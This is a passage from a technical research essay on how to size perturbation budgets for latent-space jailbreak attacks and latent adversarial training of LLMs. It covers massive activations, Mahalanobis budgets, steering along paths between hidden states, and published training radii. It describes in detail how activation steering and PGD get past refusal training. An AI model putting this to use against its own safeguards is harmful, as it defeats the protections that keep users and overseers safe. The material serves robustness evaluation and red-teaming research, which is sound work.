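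Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise and disappear. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the 7th of 36 layers and vanish in the last two. Experimenters often perturb the middle layers, so they are likely to encounter these values. Massive activations are still common. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found them in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with values of about 400 in Llama 3.2 1B.

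A rule based on the largest coordinate takes its scale from these values. Suppose that in the illustrative model one coordinate of the first token is 500, while the other tokens still have length 50 and a largest coordinate of 10. The 0.5% rule now allows a change of 2.5 in every coordinate of every token. The longest such perturbation has length 2.5 × √3,072 ≈ 139, which is 277% of the typical norm, compared with 5.5% without the large coordinate. One large coordinate in the first token therefore lets the attacker completely overwrite the other tokens.

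The problem can be worse in real models than in this example. The figures for LLaMA2-7B imply that an ordinary hidden state has a length of roughly 20 to 30. Half a percent of 2,622 is about 13, and a change of that size in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of 839, or about 30 to 40 times that of the hidden state. Even the 0.05% setting would allow a change about three or four times as long as the hidden state.

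Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B rather than Llama 2. It is a larger model from the same family as the one in which Mao and colleagues found values of about 400. Jiang and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over every token, and they do not mention excluding any. Their largest L-infinity budget may therefore have been far bigger than 0.5% suggests. This could also distort comparisons between layers. They found that vulnerability at the smaller budgets drops sharply in the final layers, which they attribute to how little computation remains. However, if late blocks cancel the massive activations, the budget shrinks there too, which might explain part of the drop.

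The mean norm is less sensitive but still affected. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared the norm of the first token with the norms of other tokens in sixteen models. The table gives the highest ratio at any layer for some of these models.

| Model | Highest first-token norm ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 10 to 42 |
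| Gemma-3-12b | 11 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 1.5 to 2.7 |

If one of N tokens has a norm k times that of the others, the mean norm is (N − 1 + k)/N times the ordinary norm. With k = 310 and a 100-token prompt, the mean is about four times too large, so a nominal 6% budget is about 25% for an ordinary token. With a 25-token prompt, the budget is about 80%, so attackers have much more room on short prompts. With k = 4 and 100 tokens, the error is negligible. The ratio peaks at 310 at layer 2, so the effect is smaller at other layers. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether their mean includes the first token, so their 6% could also understate the budget for ordinary tokens.

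### Repairs

The simplest fix is to use the median token norm instead of the mean. The median barely changes unless a large share of the tokens carry massive activations. For a rule based on the largest coordinate, an experimenter can take the median of each token's largest coordinate. In the illustrative case, this brings M back from 500 to 10 and the 0.5% budget from 277% to 5.5%.

It is cleaner still to state an L-infinity budget as a fraction p of the typical root mean square of the coordinates, ρ/√d. The longest perturbation of one token then has length pρ, so a 6% budget allows the same maximum length as it would under an L2 rule. The scale no longer depends on the choice of axes, although the limit still does, as with any L-infinity limit.

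Leaving the first token out of the average also helps, though it isn't always enough. Many models place a special start token before every text. When Mao and colleagues left this token out of the input, the first ordinary token developed massive activations instead. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B, massive activations occur on the first full stop when there is no start token, and on the start token when there is one. If the start token is placed after the first full stop, they occur on both. Experimenters can instead exclude tokens by the size of their activations, for example all those with activations more than ten times as long as the median, without knowing in advance which tokens these will be.

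The experimenter also has to decide whether the attacker may perturb the tokens left out of the average. In the illustrative case, a limit of 3.0 is 6% of an ordinary token's length but 0.6% of the first token's. A limit scaled to each token's own length would allow a push of about 30 on the first token. Later tokens attend heavily to the first one, so a push of that size might disrupt the whole model rather than its refusal in particular. Setting massive activations to zero does disrupt the whole model, but it removes nearly all of the token's length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a 6% change. Until someone tests this, it seems safest to leave such tokens unperturbed and report that choice.

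These repairs work only if the experimenter applies them at each layer. In models with massive activations, the mean and maximum activation size jump at the layer where the massive activations first appear and drop where they vanish. A budget scaled to either one rises and falls with it, so a chart of attack success by layer could show a band of layers that look fragile only because their budget is larger. The median avoids the jump because it follows the gradual growth of ordinary tokens' activations.

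The table applies the published rules to a 100-token prompt in the illustrative model, where the activations of ordinary tokens have length 50 and a largest coordinate of 10. In the last column, the first token also has a coordinate of 500. All percentages are relative to an ordinary token. The L-infinity rows give the longest perturbation the limit allows.

| Rule | Relative L2 budget | Turn from a perpendicular push | Relative L2 budget with the large coordinate |
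|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L2 limit of 6.0 | 12% | 6.8° | 12% |
| Jiang and colleagues, L2 attack: 6% of the mean norm | 6% | 3.4° | 6.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, steering: 3% to 24% of the mean norm | 3% to 24% | 1.7° to 13.5° | 3.3% to 26% |
| Jiang and colleagues, L-infinity attack: 0.05% of the largest coordinate | 0.55% | 0.3° | 28% |
| The same attack at 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.6° | 55% |
| The same attack at 0.5% | 5.5% | 3.2° | 277% |
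| Gu and colleagues: matched mean and standard deviation | 100% | 45° | 100% |

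## How far do activations move between ordinary prompts?

A relative budget measures a perturbation as a fraction of the hidden state's norm. To judge whether the perturbation is unusually large, we also need to know how much hidden states differ between ordinary prompts. A 6% perturbation is tiny if rewording a request moves the hidden state by 30% of its norm, but large if rewording moves it by only 2%.

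### From cosine similarity to distance

Researchers usually report how alike two hidden states are as a cosine similarity c. If both states have length ρ, the squared distance between them is ρ² + ρ² − 2ρ²c, so

‖h₁ − h₂‖ = ρ√(2 − 2c).

Two states can have a high similarity and still be far apart. At a similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is 32% of the norm, and a distance of 6% requires a similarity of 0.998.

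| Cosine similarity | Distance, as a share of the norm | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 6% | 3.6° |
| 0.99 | 14% | 8° |
| 0.95 | 32% | 18° |
| 0.8 | 63% | 37° |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60° |
| 0.2 | 126% | 78° |
| 0 | 141% | 90° |

The formula assumes equal lengths. For lengths ρ₁ and ρ₂, the squared distance is (ρ₁ − ρ₂)² + ρ₁ρ₂(2 − 2c). If the similarity is 0.998 and one state is 10% longer than the other, the distance is 12% of the shorter state's norm, about twice what the simple formula gives. The correction matters little at low similarities. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much the length of the last prompt token's hidden state varies in seven models. The length varied fairly little in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models but much more in Gemma, so the simple formula is less reliable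 for Gemma.

### Distances in real models

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three models and compared their last-token hidden states. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. If the norms are roughly equal, the distance between unrelated passages is about 126% of the norm in Llama and Mistral, and 63% in Pythia. A 6% budget is therefore about a twentieth of that distance in Llama and Mistral, and a tenth in Pythia.

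The average similarity changed little from layer to layer, so a fixed percentage of the norm is a roughly fixed share of the distance between texts at every layer. This supports scaling the budget to each layer's norm.

Pythia's high similarity means that its hidden states for different texts have a large component in common. For states of equal length, the average similarity c is the share of the squared length that comes from this common component. A state therefore typically deviates from the average state by ρ√(1 − c), which is 45% of the norm in Pythia and 89% in Llama. A perturbation of 6% of the norm is thus 13% of the typical deviation in Pythia and 7% in Llama.

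These figures may not carry over to refusal tests. They come from three base models, which lack the chat training that teaches refusal. In a chat model, the last token before the answer is usually part of a fixed template, which probably makes the hidden states more alike across prompts. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the hidden states of the strongest current models are not public.

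There seem to be no published distances between paraphrases as a share of the activation norm. *Same Question, Different Words* comes closest. It measures L2 distances between last-token states halfway through Llama-2-13b-chat, using 100 queries with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be farther from the original query than two paraphrases typically were from each other. That distance correlated only modestly with the loss of answer quality (rank correlation 0.36). The paper plots the distances but does not relate them to the norm, so they can't be compared with a 6% budget.

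How far activations move also depends on the layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrases have dissimilar hidden states in early layers, where the different wording dominates, and similar ones in the central layers. It combines the last three tokens of each sentence, so its similarities don't convert directly into distances for one hidden state. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares the same question in different languages and finds that matching and unrelated questions follow clearly different trends across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. A budget equal to the paraphrase distance would therefore change with depth, even as a percentage of the norm.

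Replacing a harmful request with a harmless one moves the hidden state, but it is unclear how far. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones while keeping most of the words. They averaged the differences between the paired hidden states in Vicuna 13B to get a "harmfulness" vector. The average state for harmful questions had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with this vector. If the harmful and harmless averages are equally long, they are 2 × 0.55 = 110% of that length apart. But if the harmless average is 10% shorter, distances of 21% and 89% of the harmful average's length both fit. The move could therefore be small or very large, and we would need the vectors' lengths to tell which.

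Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that wording can matter as much as intent. Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse had hidden states more similar to those of malicious requests than ordinary harmless requests did. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts therefore depends on which harmless prompts a researcher picks.

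Published work on jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get it answered, has the same gap. Ball and colleagues subtracted the hidden state of the plain request from that of the wrapped one. The differences clustered by type of jailbreak, and the average differences for most types had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so different jailbreaks push the state in partly the same direction. They did not report how large the differences were relative to the hidden state's norm.

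Training can also change the jailbreak distance. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model to shrink the L2 distance between the plain and wrapped versions of a prompt at the final tokens they share, typically about six. They cite earlier work in which this method narrowed the distance, while a method that trains on outputs to produce the same behaviour widened it. If an experimenter set each model's budget to its own jailbreak distance, the attacker would have a smaller budget against the model trained on activations than against the one trained on outputs. To compare the models, the experimenter would have to measure the distance on one reference model and use it as the budget for both.

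### Scaling a budget to the variation

The simplest budget based on the spread of real hidden states uses only their length. *MAxBench* (2026) records the lengths of the shortest and longest last-token states across 805 ordinary instructions, then checks how many of its artificial states fall in that range. This rules out extreme lengths but allows any direction. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness from hidden states. The classifiers worked about as well on direction alone as on the full state, but little better than chance on length alone, so an ordinary length is weak evidence that a state is ordinary.

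A stricter rule divides each coordinate of the perturbation by that coordinate's standard deviation sᵢ across real prompts:

√((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δ_d/s_d)²) ≤ κ

Here κ is a budget in standard deviations. Casper and colleagues use a related normalised metric in latent adversarial training. The rule still depends on the choice of axes, and it ignores correlations between coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of both:

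√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ κ

The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying hidden states by Σ^(−1/2), called whitening, makes the variance 1 in every direction and removes correlations, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary L2 length after whitening. An experimenter can run PGD on the whitened perturbation with an L2 limit of κ, then convert the result back. Rotating or rescaling the hidden states changes Σ to match, so the same κ still applies.

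An example with two coordinates shows how a Mahalanobis limit differs from a plain L2 limit. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A push of 3 has a Mahalanobis length of 0.3 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second. If real states follow a bell curve, the first push moves an average state to a region 96% as dense as the centre, while the second moves it to a region 1% as dense. Even a push of 15 along the first coordinate is less abnormal than a push of 2 along the second.

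Correlations can have the same effect even when the standard deviations are equal. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, they nearly always rise and fall together. The pushes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same L2 norm and the same size under the coordinate-by-coordinate rule, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.0 and 6.3.

This budget also changes which attack works best. For small perturbations, the best push is in the direction −Σg rather than −g, where g is the gradient, so it favours directions in which real states vary a lot. How far the attacker can push towards compliance therefore depends on the prompts used to compute Σ. If they include both harmful and harmless requests, activations vary a lot along the direction that separates the two, and the budget allows long pushes along it. If the prompts are all harmless, activations may vary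 little along that direction, in which case the budget allows only short pushes.

Activations can vary much more in some directions than in others. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that one direction accounted for 37% of the final-layer variance across harmless, malicious and wrongly refused prompts, and the next accounted for 10%. If the other 53% were spread evenly over the remaining 4,094 directions, the same Mahalanobis budget would allow a push 53 times as long in the top direction as in any of those.

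Rules such as "within three standard deviations" are a poor guide to κ. In d dimensions, a typical real state has a Mahalanobis distance of about √d from the average, or 55 for d = 3,072. If the states are normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 78. A push of nine standard deviations in a single direction adds 81 to the squared distance, so a check of total distance alone could easily miss it. A limit on the edited state's distance from the average is therefore much looser than a limit of the same form on the perturbation.

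### Estimating the covariance

With 3,072 coordinates, the covariance matrix Σ has about 4.7 million distinct entries. A sample of N hidden states varies in at most N − 1 independent directions. If N is 3,072 or less, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the usual remedy, though it whitens hidden states to compare directions, not to set a budget. It estimates Σ at each layer from 600 prompts and adds 0.001 to every variance so that the matrix can be inverted. With d = 3,072, at least 2,473 directions would get their whole estimated variance from that constant, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.03. If this Σ were used to set a budget, a push of length 3 in one of those directions would count as 95 standard deviations, so an attacker could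 barely move outside the directions in which the sample varied. The constant is also absolute, so rescaling the model would change the budget. Setting it to a fraction of the average variance avoids that problem, but the fraction is still a choice.

Sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the sample has 10,000 independent hidden states. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the estimated variances along the sample's own main directions still range from about 0.2 to 2.4. Inverting the covariance matrix gives too much weight to the directions with the smallest estimates, so a push along the worst of them counts as more than twice its true size. Extra tokens from the same text help less than extra texts, because hidden states within a text resemble each other. Sampling error is still fixable for open models, where collecting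 a million hidden states mostly takes compute.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of dimensions instead. It detects jailbreaks by projecting hidden states into a low-dimensional subspace and comparing each state's Mahalanobis distances to the centres of two groups, estimated from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. It also adds a constant to the variances. Projection suits a detector, which can ignore the discarded directions. A budget that used projection would need a second rule for those directions, because otherwise an attacker could push along them without limit.

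Their results also show that an ordinary-looking hidden state can precede a harmful answer. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for jailbreaks often overlapped with the benign region, and they moved towards the malicious region only as the model wrote its answer.

### Moving between two real states

Another way to keep a perturbation natural is to allow only moves towards another real state. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, restrict each edited state to the line between the current state h for a harmful request and the matching state b for a similar harmless one:

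h′ = h + α(b − h), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

If the two states have equal norm ρ and cosine similarity c, the perturbation has length αρ√(2 − 2c), so its size at a given α depends on the pair. At α = 0.5, it is 16% of the norm when the similarity is 0.95 and 63% when it is 0.2. The perturbation's direction is restricted much more tightly than its size, because the attacker sets one coefficient per chosen layer rather than every coordinate of every token's perturbation. The line between the states has a natural endpoint at α = 1, but there the harmful request's state is entirely replaced, and an answer may no longer concern that request.

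Xing and colleagues acknowledge that staying on the line does not guarantee a normal state. One reason is that the midpoint of two states of length ρ is shorter than either state. Its length is ρ√((1 + c)/2), which is 77% of ρ when their cosine similarity c is 0.2. This difference in length could itself matter. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered models strongly, lengthening the steered states by 20% without changing their direction cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8.

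The midpoint can also have an abnormal direction. One widely held view is that a hidden state is the sum of a few active features from a very large set. If so, the midpoint of two unrelated states contains the features of both at half strength, and ordinary text may never produce that mixture.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states for each answer. The averages for the seven days of the week formed a loop. They then moved the hidden state from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the averages. Along the curve, the model's answer passed smoothly through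 the days in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint of some straight paths across their tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer.

Straight-line distance also predicted changes in behaviour less well than distance along the curve. For questions about people's ages, the correlations with the distance between the model's output distributions were 0.36 and 0.999, respectively. For weekdays, they were 0.89 and 0.99. Two perturbations of equal L2 length can therefore change the model's output distribution by very different amounts.

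The weekday loop also shows a weakness in Mahalanobis budgets. The centre of the loop is the average of the points on it, so its Mahalanobis distance from the average is zero. The centre would therefore count as the most normal state under a Mahalanobis budget, even though no weekday lies there.

Other experiments also found problems with steering in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the model's prediction is a bell curve over numbers, and steering straight from a mean of 300 towards 700 produced a curve around 500 that was far too wide. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that straight paths either failed to move the model or produced incoherent states on the way, though it does not claim that a true smooth surface exists. The problem should shrink for nearby states, since straight and curved paths coincide where the surface is locally flat (*PersonaManifold*,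 2026). These studies used numbers, dates, facts and personas, so it is not yet known whether states between refusal and compliance curve as strongly.

### Could a prompt produce the perturbed state?

A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so prompts can produce only a finite set of hidden states in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, adding a steering vector almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces exactly. An attacker could choose a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's state at one token, but the steered state would almost surely differ from that prompt's state at the next token.

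Exact matching, however, is too strict a standard for choosing a budget, because even a perturbation of a billionth of the norm would fail it. The standard should be whether some prompt produces activations close enough to the perturbed ones that the model behaves the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

Most hidden states inside a 6% L2 budget are more than 1% of the norm away from any state that a 100-token prompt can produce. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^511 such prompts, but it would take at least 6^3,072, or about 10^2,390, hidden states to come within 1% of every state in the budget. By the same count, prompts of any length up to about 470 tokens are too few to do this. But an attacker needs only the few states that break a refusal, and work on activation plateaus suggests that the model may respond the same way across a wide region around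 them.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would produce a given hidden state, using three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. For each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting hidden state with the target. This recovered the original prompt from unperturbed states. For states steered away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, no token produced a state close to the target, even at the first position. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model then answered normally. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, and they tested only ten original prompts for each kind of steering.

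In a test of longer prompts, up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests came before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its hidden states moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The prompts and the steering vector led to similar behaviour through different hidden states, so distance to a steered state is a poor measure of how close a prompt is to getting the model to stop refusing.

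A model can also resist a simple text attack but remain vulnerable to steering. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone latent adversarial training. A simple text attack succeeded on none of 572 harmful requests, while steering succeeded on 91%. They counted successes by searching answers for set phrases, which is cruder than using a judge model, but that can't explain such a large gap.

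## What budgets does latent adversarial training use, and how were they chosen?

The Llama model on which steering succeeded for 91% of requests had undergone latent adversarial training. This training perturbs the model's hidden states, so the developer has to set a perturbation budget. Several papers report the budgets they used, and someone designing a stress test might be inclined to reuse them.

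### The min-max objective

The training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(hᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here hᵢ stands for the hidden states of training prompt i, yᵢ is the desired answer, and the loss L is low when the model gives that answer. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and in the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that withstand it. Solving either problem exactly is impractical, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two.

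1. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD to find a damaging δ.
2. Keep δ in place and update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite it.
3. Update the weights on ordinary requests without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful.
4. Move on to the next batch of prompts.

Casper and colleagues let the attacker push the model away from the desired answer in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues have the attacker aim to make a specific harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Step 3 comes from this second version.

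With a budget of zero, latent adversarial training is ordinary fine-tuning. A tiny budget ε adds little, because the attacker can raise the loss by only about ε times the length of the gradient. A huge budget makes the task impossible. Suppose a harmful and a harmless request have the same number of tokens, and their hidden states differ by at most a distance D at each token. An attacker who can move every token's hidden state by D can turn the harmful request's hidden states into those of the harmless one. The later layers would then have to begin a refusal and a helpful answer from identical inputs, and the easiest solution is to refuse both requests.

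Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity by teaching it to replace its activations on those subjects with a random vector at one layer. When they perturbed the hidden states two layers earlier, they had to use a smaller ε because the model failed to unlearn with a larger one.

Blanket refusal also happens in practice. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Qwen3-8B refused 53% of 1,000 harmless requests that look toxic, while a version given latent adversarial training on harmful requests refused 99%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but it shows a risk in choosing ε by attack success and standard ability tests alone. The ability tests contain few sensitive questions, so they wouldn't reveal the increase in refusals.

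### How two 2024 studies set the limit

Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat, each at several values of ε, and plotted performance on ordinary data against robustness. They were looking for the best trade-offs between the two, so they didn't have to settle on one ε, and they did not report the values they used. One limitation they list is that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

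They also clipped the perturbed values to the range between the smallest and largest value anywhere in the batch's unperturbed hidden states, to keep the attacker out of irrelevant regions. But this range is wide. In the illustrative model, where hidden states have length 50, if the coordinates ran from −10 to 10, a vector with every coordinate at the edge of that range would have length 554. A single massive activation would widen the range for every coordinate, so the norm limit probably constrained the attacker more than the clipping did.

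Some runs used the normalised metric from the previous section, which allows larger changes in coordinates that vary more. There was no clear difference from the plain norm on any of the three tasks. Each comparison covered many values of ε, so the result suggests that training with either metric can produce about equally good models. It doesn't show that the two metrics give equivalent tests at any given perturbation size.

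Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks by perturbing activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 limit at each layer. To remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, they used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They perturbed only the prompt tokens and chose the limits with a hyperparameter sweep, trying several values and keeping the best. They did not publish the chosen values or the activation norms. Read literally, their formula applies the limit to the whole prompt, because δᵢ covers all the tokens of prompt i, but they don't state this explicitly.

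The training worked well against prompt attacks. In one such attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. This succeeded on 49% of requests to the original Llama 3 model and on 14% after refusal training alone. Adding adversarial training at the embeddings and the four layers lowered the success rate to 7%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

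They also tried the whitened budget described in the previous section when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. With the plain L2 budget, adding latent perturbations to the training reduced the model's familiarity with the books, measured after it was given a summary, from 0.116 to 0.039. Familiarity fell only from 0.130 to 0.119 with the whitened budget, but the model kept more of its general ability. The whitened runs also updated far fewer weights, which may explain part of the difference.

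### Published values from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares a steering defence with several others, including latent adversarial training at ε = 6.0. It uses the same layer numbers in four models of different depths. Layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but just past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

The effects of this training also varied widely. In the table, a higher safety score means less harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and ability is the average of scores for knowledge, instruction-following and fluency.

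| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 |

The same limit of 6.0 ruined the Llama model's general ability but barely affected the Qwen model's. One plausible reason is that Llama's hidden states have smaller norms, as the perplexity results from Gu and colleagues also suggest, so the limit is larger relative to them. The models differ in other ways too, so this is a guess without the activation norms.

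Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use latent adversarial training to stop a model from repeating confidential parts of its prompt. They set ε to 2.0 at four layers, roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through each model. They tuned their settings with a grid search that balanced confidentiality against task accuracy and general ability.

The personality study trains the model to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while the attacker pushes it to agree, with ε = 6 at the embeddings and four layers. Attack success fell as the training radius grew, but radii above 1 reduced it little further. The researchers cite this plateau as a reason to reuse ε = 6, which they had set on Qwen3-8B, for two other models.

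The gains on Qwen3-8B flattened at a limit of 1, so reusing a limit of 6 leaves some margin for models with longer hidden states. In a model whose hidden states are six times as long, it acts roughly like a limit of 1 on Qwen3-8B. In a model with shorter hidden states, it acts like a larger limit, and the sweep doesn't cover the damage that might do to general ability. The reused value worked on Mistral-7B, where eight training steps cut attack success by 82% on average without lowering the MMLU score.

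| Source | Model | Perturbed layers | L2 limit at each | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | 16 |
| Duddu and He | Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Duddu and He | Gemma-2-9B | 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Duddu and He | OLMo-2-7B | 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2.0 | 8 |
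| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | 16 |

None of the three descriptions makes clear whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt, and none gives activation norms. Without both, the limits can't be ranked. On a 100-token prompt, a limit of 2.0 per token allows a larger total perturbation than a whole-prompt limit of 6.0. Activation norms also usually grow with depth, so a fixed limit is a smaller relative budget at deeper perturbed layers.

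### Does the attacker reach the limit?

The stated budget can also overstate the size of the attack, because PGD may stop well short of it. The sparse-autoencoder comparison used 16 steps at a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.001. Optimisers such as Adam move each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every step, or about 0.016 over 16 steps. For one token of Llama-3.1-8B, that gives a norm of about 0.016 × √4,096 ≈ 1.0, so a perturbation that started at zero would stay well below a per-token limit of 6.0. By the same arithmetic, Duddu and He's eight steps at the same learning rate would reach a norm of about 0.5, when their limit was 2.0.

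Plain gradient steps could go further, but they would reach the limit only if the gradients were very long, with an average length of at least 375 in the first case and 250 in the second. A perturbation that started at a random point near the edge of the budget would be long enough, but its direction would be mostly random, because a move of 1.0 turns a vector of length 6 by at most about 10 degrees. A whole-prompt limit largely avoids this problem, because moves of 1.0 at each of 100 tokens have a combined norm of 10.

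This might explain the plateau in the personality study, which also used 16 steps and a model with 4,096 coordinates. If its learning rate was also 0.001 and its perturbations started near zero, attackers with per-token budgets of 2 and 6 would have produced the same perturbations. Reporting the lengths the perturbations reached would show whether this happened.

Attacks used in training have few steps because they take a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight PGD steps take up about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. To reduce this, they searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with some of its feed-forward neurons removed. They then tested the trained model, a film-review classifier built on Pythia-1.4B, with an attack that optimises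 text added to the end of the input.

This attack succeeded 26% of the time when PGD had used the full model during training. When PGD had instead used a copy missing a carefully chosen quarter of the neurons, the attack succeeded 33% of the time. With a random quarter missing, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 97% against the undefended model. Training on poorly chosen perturbations therefore gave almost no protection, so the size of a training budget is of little use without a description of how the perturbations were found.

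### Training budgets as test budgets

Researchers chose these budgets for their effects on prompt attacks, leakage and general ability, none of which shows how far a real attacker could push a hidden state. Casper and colleagues did not aim to resist attackers with access to the hidden states, and they also warn that a model robust to latent attacks could create a false sense of security.

A radius that works well for training may not suit testing. In the personality study, models trained with radii of 1 and 6 resisted jailbreaks almost equally well, but a model could pass a test at radius 1 and fail at radius 6. Testing each model at its own training radius is also unfair, because models trained with a smaller radius get an easier test.

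A test at the training radius ε mainly checks whether the training achieved its own objective. That objective doesn't include perturbations longer than ε, so passing the test doesn't show whether the model still refuses at 1.1ε. Prompt attacks can't show this either, because the distance they move the hidden states is usually unknown.

The steering test by Mishra and colleagues went beyond prompt attacks, but a single success rate isn't enough to tell why the trained model failed. The steering vector may have been longer than the training perturbations, or it may have pointed in a direction that PGD had not found. An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating the training attack at several multiples of the training radius, then testing the steering direction at the same lengths.

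Training can also change how strong an attack a given ε allows. If training against a fixed limit makes a model's hidden states longer, as it did in the networks trained by Goodfellow and colleagues, the model will appear more robust at the same ε even if its refusals are no firmer. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing the layers of their text classifier by setting ε to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. The attacker's limit then grows with the hidden states, so lengthening them doesn't make the model appear more robust.

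## Why might jailbreak success jump at a certain budget?

Suppose a model refuses nearly every harmful request at a budget of 3% of the activation norm and complies with nearly every one at 6%. The simplest explanation is that the prompts have similar critical radii, so most refusals fail at about the same budget. Each refusal may also fail abruptly, if the model responds hardly at all to small perturbations but strongly to slightly larger ones. Abrupt failures can sharpen a jump in the success rate but can't produce one alone, because the success rate rises gradually when prompts have widely different critical radii.

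### The success curve as a distribution

An attacker with budget ε and a perfect search breaks every prompt whose critical radius is at most ε. The success rate at ε is therefore the share of prompts with radii up to ε, or the cumulative distribution of the radii. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting this curve for classifiers instead of reporting the result at a single budget. In one of its examples, every data point lies at the same L2 distance from the boundary between two classes, so the curve jumps from zero to one at that distance.

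For a less extreme case, suppose the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, which makes the radii log-normal. If the median radius is M and the logarithms have standard deviation s (the log-spread), then

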